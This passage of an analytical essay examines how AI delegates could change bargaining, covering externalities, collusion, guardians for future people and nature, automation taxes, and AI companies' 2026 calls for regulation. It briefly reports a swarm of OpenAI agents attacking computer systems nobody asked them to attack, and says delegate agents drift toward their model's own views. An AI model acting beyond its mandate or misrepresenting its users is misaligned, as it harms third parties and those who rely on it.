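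Unequal delegates could still affect the vote. Sharp and colleagues warn that wealthy groups could use large numbers of agents to flood public consultations or produce personalised propaganda. Even if votes were equal, their independence would depend on the information that people and their delegates received. But broad access to agents could also help small local groups draft proposals and run campaigns that they could not otherwise afford.

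A vote doesn't change the parties' options elsewhere, either. If the town votes for clean air, a factory that employs half of its residents can announce that it will move. Even with one vote each, most residents may then vote to allow the smoke.

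## People affected by deals they are not party to

The town downwind had no say when the ten polluting firms built their tall chimney, unlike the townspeople who vote to allow the smoke. AI delegates make both good and harmful deals easier to reach, so people outside the negotiations could end up worse off than if nobody had a delegate.

Suppose two firms can make a deal that gains them $10 each and costs 50 outsiders $1 each. The firms gain $20 and the outsiders lose $50, a net loss of $30. The firms won't make the deal if negotiating costs each of them $12, but they will if AI delegates cut that cost to $1.

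The outsiders could pay the firms to drop the deal, since the firms would accept anything above 20. But that negotiation has 52 parties instead of two. The table assumes that every party to a negotiation bears the same cost, that the outsiders have no legal right to block the deal, and that none of them free-rides:

| Negotiating cost per party | What happens | Combined result for all 52 |
|---|---|---|
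| 12 | No deal | 0 |
| 5 | The firms make the deal | −40 |
| 1 | The firms make the deal | −32 |
| 0.1 | The outsiders pay the firms to drop it | −5.2 |

The firms go ahead once the cost falls below 10, but the outsiders can't afford to stop them until it falls below 0.6. Forethought expects wealthy users to benefit before whole societies do, so in practice the firms' costs may also fall first. If the law required the outsiders' consent, the firms would have to pay 50 for a deal worth 20, so they wouldn't make it.

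### Signing because the others will

People can lose in a similar way even when they are invited to sign. Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) studies deals in which one organiser makes offers to many people and each acceptance affects the others.

Suppose a factory needs residents' consent to release smoke. Each of ten residents can permit one unit, which earns the factory 3 and harms every resident by 1. Each unit causes 10 of harm in total, far more than it earns. But the resident who permits it suffers only 1 of that harm, so the factory can buy each consent for slightly more than 1. All ten residents sign, leaving the factory with a profit of about 20 and the residents with a combined loss of about 90.

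None of the residents made a mistake by signing, because one who refused while the others signed would still have breathed nine units of smoke and received no payment.

In Segal's model, the organiser only has to offer each person what they would get by refusing while everyone else accepts. The organiser's profit is therefore the total gain to everyone in the deal, minus the sum of what each person would get by refusing. In the example, the profit is −70 − (−90) = 20. An organiser can raise its profit by making the deal more valuable or by making refusal worse.

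If other people's contracts don't affect someone who refuses, only the first method works, and the outcome is efficient for the organiser and the people it deals with. If the contracts harm those who refuse, the organiser tends to sign up too many people. Segal's examples include a monopolist who pays customers not to buy from a rival, so that the rival never enters the market, and employers who hire workers on condition that they don't join a union.

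Delegates could write cleverer contracts, but these might not help the residents. The factory could offer to release no smoke if all ten sign and each pays it slightly less than 9. If anyone refuses, the other nine contracts permit nine units. A resident who expects the others to sign will pay, because refusing would cost 9. The air stays clean, but the residents lose as much as before, and the factory collects nearly 90 instead of 20. Segal proves that an organiser who can make offers conditional on everyone's replies will choose an efficient outcome and threaten anyone who refuses with the harshest punishment available. In very large groups, this result fails if a few replies are likely to get lost.

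A law that made the factory fully compensate anyone who refused would protect the residents in both cases. They would then lose nothing by refusing, and the factory would have to pay 100 for smoke that earns it 30.

### When distrust protects outsiders

Segal calls an outcome efficient if it is best for the contracting parties together. He acknowledges that efficiency in this sense has no moral force when a deal also affects others, such as consumers. One of his examples, with the numbers changed, shows why.

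A supplier sells fruit to two shops. If the shops sell 60 crates in total, shoppers pay £60 a crate, and if they sell 80, shoppers pay £40. Ignoring costs, the three businesses together earn the most, £3,600, when the shops sell 60. But if the supplier negotiates with each shop in secret, it can agree to sell 30 crates to the first and then sell more than 30 to the second, which lowers the price the first shop can charge. Both shops expect this, so they end up selling 40 crates each, and the three businesses together earn £3,200.

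An AI auditor that let each shop check the other's contract would solve the problem for the businesses. They would go back to 60 crates and earn £400 more. Shoppers would lose £1,400 because they would buy fewer crates and pay more for each.

Collusion is a serious danger for coordination technology. Forethought worries about AI companies colluding against the rest of society. It notes that small cliques with clear interests already recognise what they have in common more easily than the general public does. It also suggests that people could become more selfish if automated contracts replaced social ties that now reward them for considering others.

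Forethought responds that large groups could use the same tools to defend themselves. That is possible, but only if they get the tools in time, and Forethought gives no estimate of how likely that is. Krier's delegates would put the law ahead of their users, so they should refuse to join an illegal cartel, but they would have no reason to refuse the tall chimney if it was legal.

### Why people are missing from a deal

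Free riders stay out by choice. Other people are missing for reasons that call for different remedies:

| Who is missing | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| People without a delegate | A tenant who can't afford one | A publicly funded delegate |
| People with a delegate but no entitlement | A town downwind of a legal chimney | A right to clean air or compensation |
| People who don't know they are harmed | Tenants whose rents are high because nobody built more homes | Monitoring and disclosure |
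| Future people | Somebody born in 2080 | A guardian with rights to defend |
| Animals | Fish in a river that receives a factory's waste | A guardian with rights to defend |

One remedy won't do another's job. Excellent delegates would not give the town downwind a right to clean air.

Krier is most concerned with people who don't know what they are losing, whom he calls an "unconscious blob", a phrase borrowed from the columnist Janan Ganesh. To protect them, he would require those who block a project to compensate the people they hurt, with delegates working out the losses. Suppose stopping a block of flats is worth £10,000 to each of 20 homeowners but would cost 1,000 tenants £400 each in higher rent. No tenant would fight a planning campaign over £400. Under Krier's rule, however, the homeowners would have to pay £400,000 to protect something worth £200,000 to them, so they would let the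 building go ahead.

Krier's rule would help tenants who didn't know about the project and give them an entitlement they now lack. It would also reach people without a delegate if the public provided one, as he suggests. But it applies only to coalitions that block something, so it wouldn't cover the two firms in the first example. If it covered every harmful deal, the firms would owe the outsiders 50 and would drop their deal. That would be Pigou's remedy of liability for damage, administered by delegates.

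Someone would also have to discover the harm. A delegate can search public records, but it can't read a confidential contract between two firms. One of Forethought's designs would give AI systems secure access to an institution's internal records to report where the records contradict its public statements, without revealing the rest. Forethought thinks this could have prevented hundreds of wrongful prosecutions in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal. Existing oversight bodies could use a simple version now, but continuous access to institutions' records would probably need new laws.

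Krier doesn't discuss future people or animals. Neither can tell a delegate what they want, so somebody else has to decide what it should ask for.

### Guardians for future people

There is no agreed way to appoint a representative for people who don't exist yet. Zwarthoed (2018) asks how many representatives they should have and how to select them. Byskov and Hyams, in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?*, propose judging candidates by whether future generations would accept them (the "hypothetical acceptance criterion"), but nobody can check this until it is too late to replace the representative.

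Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, searched the world's liberal democracies and found 25 public bodies whose job includes bringing future people's interests into political decisions, 16 of which still existed. Almost all could give advice and make recommendations, but only four could force politicians to respond.

The two offices with the most unusual powers closed amid political quarrels and changes of government, Israel's in 2005 and Hungary's in 2011. Israel's parliament created a commissioner in 2001 who could delay legislation. The commissioner reviewed or initiated dozens of bills, and tried to keep as many choices as possible open for future people instead of guessing what they would want. Hungary's ombudsman, created in 2008, could go to court. Hungary replaced the ombudsman with a deputy commissioner who can reach the government only through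 a superior.

Rose's figures suggest a wider pattern. Only four of the nine independent guardians survived, compared with eight of the ten less powerful councils of interest groups such as businesses and unions. The numbers are small, and some governments closed one guardian to create another. Still, future people can't vote to protect their representative, and the politicians it inconveniences can abolish it.

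Wales has the best-known surviving office for future generations. Minnis (2026), in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*, explains that Welsh ministers appoint the Future Generations Commissioner for seven years, after consulting a parliamentary committee. The Commissioner oversees 55 public bodies, including the ministers.

Under the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, the Future Generations Commissioner can review how a public body treats long-term interests, require it to provide information and recommend changes. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, in which case it must publish its reasons. According to the Caerphilly Observer, the former Welsh minister Mick Antoniw told a parliamentary committee that the Commissioner has few if any powers to hold public bodies to account.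 That seems slightly harsh, because having to explain a refusal in public can embarrass a council. But the Commissioner can't stop a project, so when the office called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, it couldn't impose one.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by "Ameerah", a fictional ten-year-old from 2050. She thanks present-day Wales for the difficult decisions that gave her clean air. The message is harmless, but a real ten-year-old in 2050 might have preferred lower public debt or more houses, and can't tell the Commissioner so today.

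### What could future people offer?

A delegate for future people also has nothing to trade. Suppose a flood wall costs £100 million today and will prevent £300 million of damage in 60 years. The people it protects might be willing to pay for it, but they can't send money back in time. A government could borrow the £100 million and leave them to repay it, which might suit everyone. But the government would be making the deal without their consent, and it could just as easily borrow the money to spend on today's voters.

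The law could give future people an entitlement instead. For example, a guardian might control the right to an underground water supply that will be worth £20 million in 50 years, and a company might offer £5 million to use it up now. If the guardian invests the money at 3% a year after inflation, it grows to about £22 million, enough to cover the value of the water. At 2% it grows to only about £13 million. The guardian has to decide how much risk to accept without being able to ask the people it represents, as a faithful delegate could ask a living user. A government might also spend the fund before it reaches them.

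Representing future people may not help animals. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* points out that future humans may neglect animals' interests, and that giving future humans more resources could increase suffering, as economic growth did when it made factory farming possible. The paper still favours representing future generations, but a guardian for future people and a guardian for animals would sometimes bargain for conflicting terms.

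### Animals and rivers

Unlike future people, animals already exist and can be observed. Biologists can see which parts of a river a fish avoids, so a delegate for the fish would have some evidence of what it needs, although the fish still couldn't reject an offer or dismiss the delegate.

Nature also has few rights to bargain with. The law mostly treats animals as property that deserves humane treatment, and *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that attempts to give them legal personality have had little success. But lawmakers can give legal personality to parts of nature. According to *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, after a struggle of more than a century. A river with legal rights can be a party to a dispute, but humans have to decide which outcomes to seek on its behalf.

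Some towns have tried ways of doing this. The World Economic Forum's *Why local governments are tuning in to nature's voices in public consultations* (2025) describes an assembly in the Belgian city of Mechelen, where each participant represented a particular plant, bird or other animal and toured the river by boat. They drew up 15 principles, including a recommendation to return 30% of the riverbanks to the wild. The principles came from people who had tried hard to imagine the interests of other species, which is probably better than ignoring those interests.

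### AI delegates without a user

Developers are now building AI systems that speak for those who are absent. One organisation, Nature Perspectives, has made conversational versions of animals, plants, a river and a rock. According to Participedia, it chooses what to represent based on each project's aims, and partner institutions help supply the ecological knowledge. The partners therefore influence both what is represented and what information the AI is given about it. A property developer that commissioned an AI to represent otters in its own planning application would have a conflict of interest.

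*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) tested AI stand-ins for absent people. While nineteen students discussed how to make their campus more sustainable, an AI tool transcribed the conversation, suggested people whom the policies might affect, and wrote a short biography and a set of objections for each. Several of these characters owned small businesses, which the students had overlooked. The students then proposed questions about such businesses for a panel of experts.

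Participants said the tool started useful discussions, but one warned that it could become a poor substitute for inviting the people themselves. The objection is fair here because the university could have asked some real shopkeepers. Fulay and Roy also note that language models tend to predict the opinions of minorities less accurately. Their study had no comparison group, so the students might have thought of the shopkeepers without the tool if they had talked for another half-hour.

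An AI that represents nature may change how people explain their decisions more than what they decide. Felix and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on ecological data about an estuary and had people use it to choose a site for a new university campus. Its users gave more thought to the environment when explaining their choice than people who used a human-centred assistant, but the two groups' final decisions did not differ significantly. The assistant could only advise, like most of the human guardians Rose studied.

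Such systems are not neutral either. In *Probing More-Than-Human Representation in Crisis Resilience Planning* (2026), researchers discussed using AI to represent other species in planning. They were concerned with how well the AI expresses a species' needs, and with what makes that representation legitimate once it enters a decision. The AI affects how people interpret those needs, and the species cannot correct it.

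Living users can provide that correction. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, starting from views those people have supplied. If an agent misstates its user's opinion, the user can object. This matters because agents assigned different political positions drift towards the underlying model's own views as they debate, according to evidence cited in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026). If a delegate for people born in 2080 drifted in this way, it might give up their water supply, and nobody in the negotiation would know that its position had changed.

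## What bargaining still needs from government

A guardian for future people can refuse to sell the water they will need in 2080 only if a law has given them a right to it. Other bargains also need government to settle who holds which rights before the talks begin, make people pay or take part when they would rather not, enforce the contract afterwards, and forbid acts whose harm no payment could compensate for.

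The parties can't settle the starting rights by bargaining, because what each side will accept depends on what happens if the talks fail (the disagreement point). Suppose the ten polluting firms and the town downwind negotiate over who should have the right to the air. If no law covers what happens when the talks fail, the firms will carry on polluting, so they will bargain as if the right were already theirs.

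Compensation fails when the harm is larger than anyone could pay for. Suppose a laboratory worth $50 million plans an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the laboratory can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss from liability is only $5,000. A delegate that served the laboratory's owners faithfully would spend no more than that on preventing the accident. Liability is even less of a deterrent to someone who wants to start a pandemic, and paying such people not to do it would encourage others to make the same threat.

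### A leaner state or a more protective one

Krier leaves such dangers to the state but still expects it to become much leaner. It would change from a "central planner" to a "framework guarantor" that enforces property rights, contracts, criminal law and constitutional rights, and leaves most other conflicts to delegates.

Several of his own safeguards need more government than that. The government would have to collect the tax on declared prices, require coalitions that veto a project to compensate the people they hurt, and fund delegates for people who can't afford them. An office that checks thousands of claims about higher rent might not be smaller than a planning department. But it might make better decisions, because it would know more about what people want.

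Kulveit wants a state that actively keeps its citizens powerful. In the earlier example of the two delivery companies, Company A's share of the income rose from 52 to 90 through eight deals that both companies signed willingly. Krier's state would enforce all eight contracts, while Kulveit's would have to notice the trend and stop it, even though each deal was lawful and left both companies better off than a fight would have. Kulveit does not explain what would keep such a state on its citizens' side once it no longer needed their work.

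### A tax that needs nobody's consent

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas ask government for something narrower. In their model, each automated task costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, of which the firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N*. They would therefore tax each automated task at

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

which is exactly what the rivals lose. In the earlier example, with ten firms and ℓ = 0.35, the tax is 0.315 of a wage. Automating the easiest task saves a firm 0.7 of a wage but costs it 0.035 in lost sales. The tax cuts its net gain from 0.665 to 0.35, and because each further task is harder to automate, the firm stops at 35% of its tasks, the joint optimum, instead of 66.5%.

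The tax doesn't require firms to sign anything, so a firm can't hold out for a better price or leave the others to make the sacrifice. The government also doesn't need to know how much each firm would save by automating, the kind of private information that ruined the developer's deal with the homeowners. Firms that save a lot will pay the tax and automate, and the others will keep their workers.

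The firms might still hate it. Their profits depend on what the government does with the money:

| Policy | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|
| No tax | 0.012 |
| Tax, with all the revenue shared among the firms | 0.061 |
| Tax, with none of the revenue returned to the firms | −0.049 |

The government would have to return about 55% of the revenue to the firms to leave them no worse off than without the tax. It could give the other 45% to laid-off workers, who would spend some of it on the industry's products. So the tax can benefit everybody, but only if the government chooses to share the gains. People who sign a voluntary deal, by contrast, expect to end up better off than if they refused. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would direct money to the workers, partly through retraining. If retraining worked, ℓ would fall, and so would the tax.

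To set the rate, the government needs to know the number of firms, the wage, the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and the share of lost wages that laid-off workers recover. Industry-wide estimates of these are enough, but the government also has to measure how much each firm automates. Rivals can't easily measure this, but a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records. Even so, a company that has used AI since its first day has no lost jobs to count.

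The government can get the tax rate somewhat wrong and still do good, because the loss grows with the square of the error. In the example, a tax at half the right rate would bring three quarters of the possible gains, assuming the firms got the revenue back, while a tax at twice the right rate would bring none.

Other facts could change the answer more. If AI also lets a firm produce more, each firm will automate partly to take customers from its rivals. These gains cancel out when every firm does the same, so the tax has to be higher to discourage the extra automation. But if laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past have usually had lasting losses of income.

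One paper compares an automation tax with retraining, a basic income, a tax on profits, employee shares and bargaining, and concludes that only the automation tax removes all the excess automation. A tax on profits fails because a firm that keeps 80% of its profit still makes the most profitable choice. A binding contract among all ten firms could also remove the excess, but the tax doesn't require the firms to agree.

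However, the government must be able to tax every firm. If one of the ten firms were abroad and sold in the same market, it would still automate 66.5% of its tasks and earn about 0.111. The nine taxed firms would earn 0.050 each, even if they got all their tax money back.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

A government that promises the revenue to laid-off workers can change its mind later. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) that this problem often prevents Coasean bargaining in politics. A ruler and citizens can remain stuck with a policy that hurts them both, even though they could share the gain from a better one, because no court or other outside power can hold the ruler to an agreement.

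Suppose citizens could spend 30 on factories that would produce goods worth 60. The ruler promises to take only 20, which would leave the citizens a profit of 10. But once the factories are running, the ruler can take 50. The citizens foresee this and build nothing, so both sides lose a deal that would have helped them. The citizens could instead offer the ruler a pension for giving up power, but then the ruler would have to trust them to keep paying it.

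Neither free negotiation nor honest delegates help with this problem, and it gets worse if one side is about to lose power. Suppose a government and its AI companies promise that everyone will share the profits once AI does most of the work. By the time the payments are due, citizens may have lost much of the leverage that their work now gives them. They would do best to secure their share early, for example by owning stock in the companies, although a government can seize stock too.

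Krier offers two answers to Acemoglu's argument. He says delegates' deals would leave a public record of what things are worth, which would make it politically damaging for a ruler to take those things. He also says governments should automate their own oversight, using AI to audit public spending and look for corruption.

In the factory example, the ruler gains an extra 30 by breaking the promise. Suppose exposure would make the ruler lose an election, a loss of 40, but the chance of exposure is only 30%. The expected loss is 12, so the ruler breaks the promise. If automated auditing raises the chance to 90%, the expected loss rises to 36 and the ruler keeps the promise. But if the ruler faces no elections and would lose only 10 from exposure, the ruler breaks the promise even when exposure is certain.

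Krier's tools could therefore do a lot of good in countries where courts and voters already punish officials, since much corruption there survives only because nobody notices it. They would do little where nobody can punish the ruler, who could also switch off the auditor. If delegates declared what everything was worth to their users, the records might even make matters worse by showing a predatory government what to take.

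### Delegates that deliberate and vote

Voting gives citizens some power over their rulers. It also lets a group act when someone holds out, although the decision binds the people who lose. When a ballot has two options, it records only which one each person prefers, so nobody can gain by exaggerating how much they care.

Deliberation might help by finding proposals that fewer people oppose. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The AI drafted several statements that the group might support, predicted how each member would rank them, and used those predictions to choose one. It then revised the statement in response to the members' criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those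 of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved somewhat closer together.

People still did the thinking in that experiment, because they wrote the opinions and criticisms themselves. Newer systems such as *Habermolt* have agents do this too, which saves time but may lose some of the benefit. Someone who hears a neighbour explain why the night buses matter may accept a compromise on noise, but may see the same compromise as a defeat if only their agent heard the explanation.

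The delegates also have to vote as their users would. Krier is encouraged by research in which AI condensed people's preferences into a few written principles, then reconstructed the preferences from those principles. But that research dealt mostly with choices between chatbot answers, and a housing plan has consequences that a user may never have thought about.

Delegates' mistakes are more likely to change a result when they all favour the same side. Suppose 48% of a town's 10,000 residents favour a plan. If each delegate has a 10% chance of misreading its user, about 48.4% of the votes will favour the plan and it will still fail. But suppose the delegates all run on a model that leans towards the plan, so they misread a tenth of its opponents and none of its supporters. The plan then gets 53.2% and passes. This kind of bias is a concern because agents seem to drift towards the views of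 the model they run on. A town could reduce it by using several models and letting residents correct their votes before the count.

Continuous voting would also give voters the ruler's problem. A town might approve a factory on condition that its owner installs filters for £5 million, then vote a month later to close it. An owner who expected this would not buy the filters. Krier recognises that constant renegotiation of property rights would discourage investment, and expects people to agree to leave some rules fixed while adjusting others, such as limits on noise. Constitutions often protect rules by requiring a larger majority to change them, but if a change needs two thirds of the votes, just over a third of voters can block it.

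### Why AI developers asked for laws

In late 2026, the heads of several AI companies said they wanted to slow down and asked governments to help. Their companies faced a problem much like that of the ten firms, and they explained why they thought voluntary agreement would not be enough. The episode doesn't test Krier's proposal, because no AI delegates bargained for the companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, began the discussion on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours, according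 to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

Any of these companies could have slowed down alone, but that was difficult because they were competing to build more powerful models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei did commit Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. That commitment was easier to make alone because letting in evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind.

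A joint slowdown also raised a legal problem, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support, while Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on the executives' public statements and did not allege that the safety concerns were fake.

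Customers have good reason to distrust rivals who agree to compete less, even if the lawsuit may look perverse. The fruit supplier and its two shops earned more by selling less, which left shoppers worse off. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The companies would profit from a cartel, so a government has to decide which agreements between rivals protect the public.

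On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Critics already doubted that companies could police themselves. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf (2026) answered in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing is in the same position as Krier's auditor under a ruler nobody can remove.

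By the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was asking for legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. They also quote the main reason for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." An accord binds at most the companies that sign it, so a company that stays out can free-ride unless a law binds it too.

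Amodei's argument allows for some voluntary action by companies. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks. Amodei also says that the company tells new recruits to let its competitors know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that the competitors then take more interest in that practice. Such pressure can spread practices that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up its lead.

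David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. He had a point about fixed costs. A $5 million audit would take 0.1% of annual sales at a company that sells $5 billion a year, but half at a start-up that sells $10 million. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, which people can download and strip of their safeguards.

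A US law also cannot bind Chinese companies. Amodei opposes a general pause partly for this reason, and writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. To slow down further, they would need a treaty, and no court could make a powerful country keep it. ABC News reports that he thinks countries could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, and would find it much harder to agree on a speed limit for self-improving AI. He argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", so a country might keep such an agreement out of self-interest.

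Laws also take time. Amodei compared political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Eleven weeks after the September essay, Congress had passed nothing. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when the Democrats take control of Congress in January, although the White House may resist any bill.
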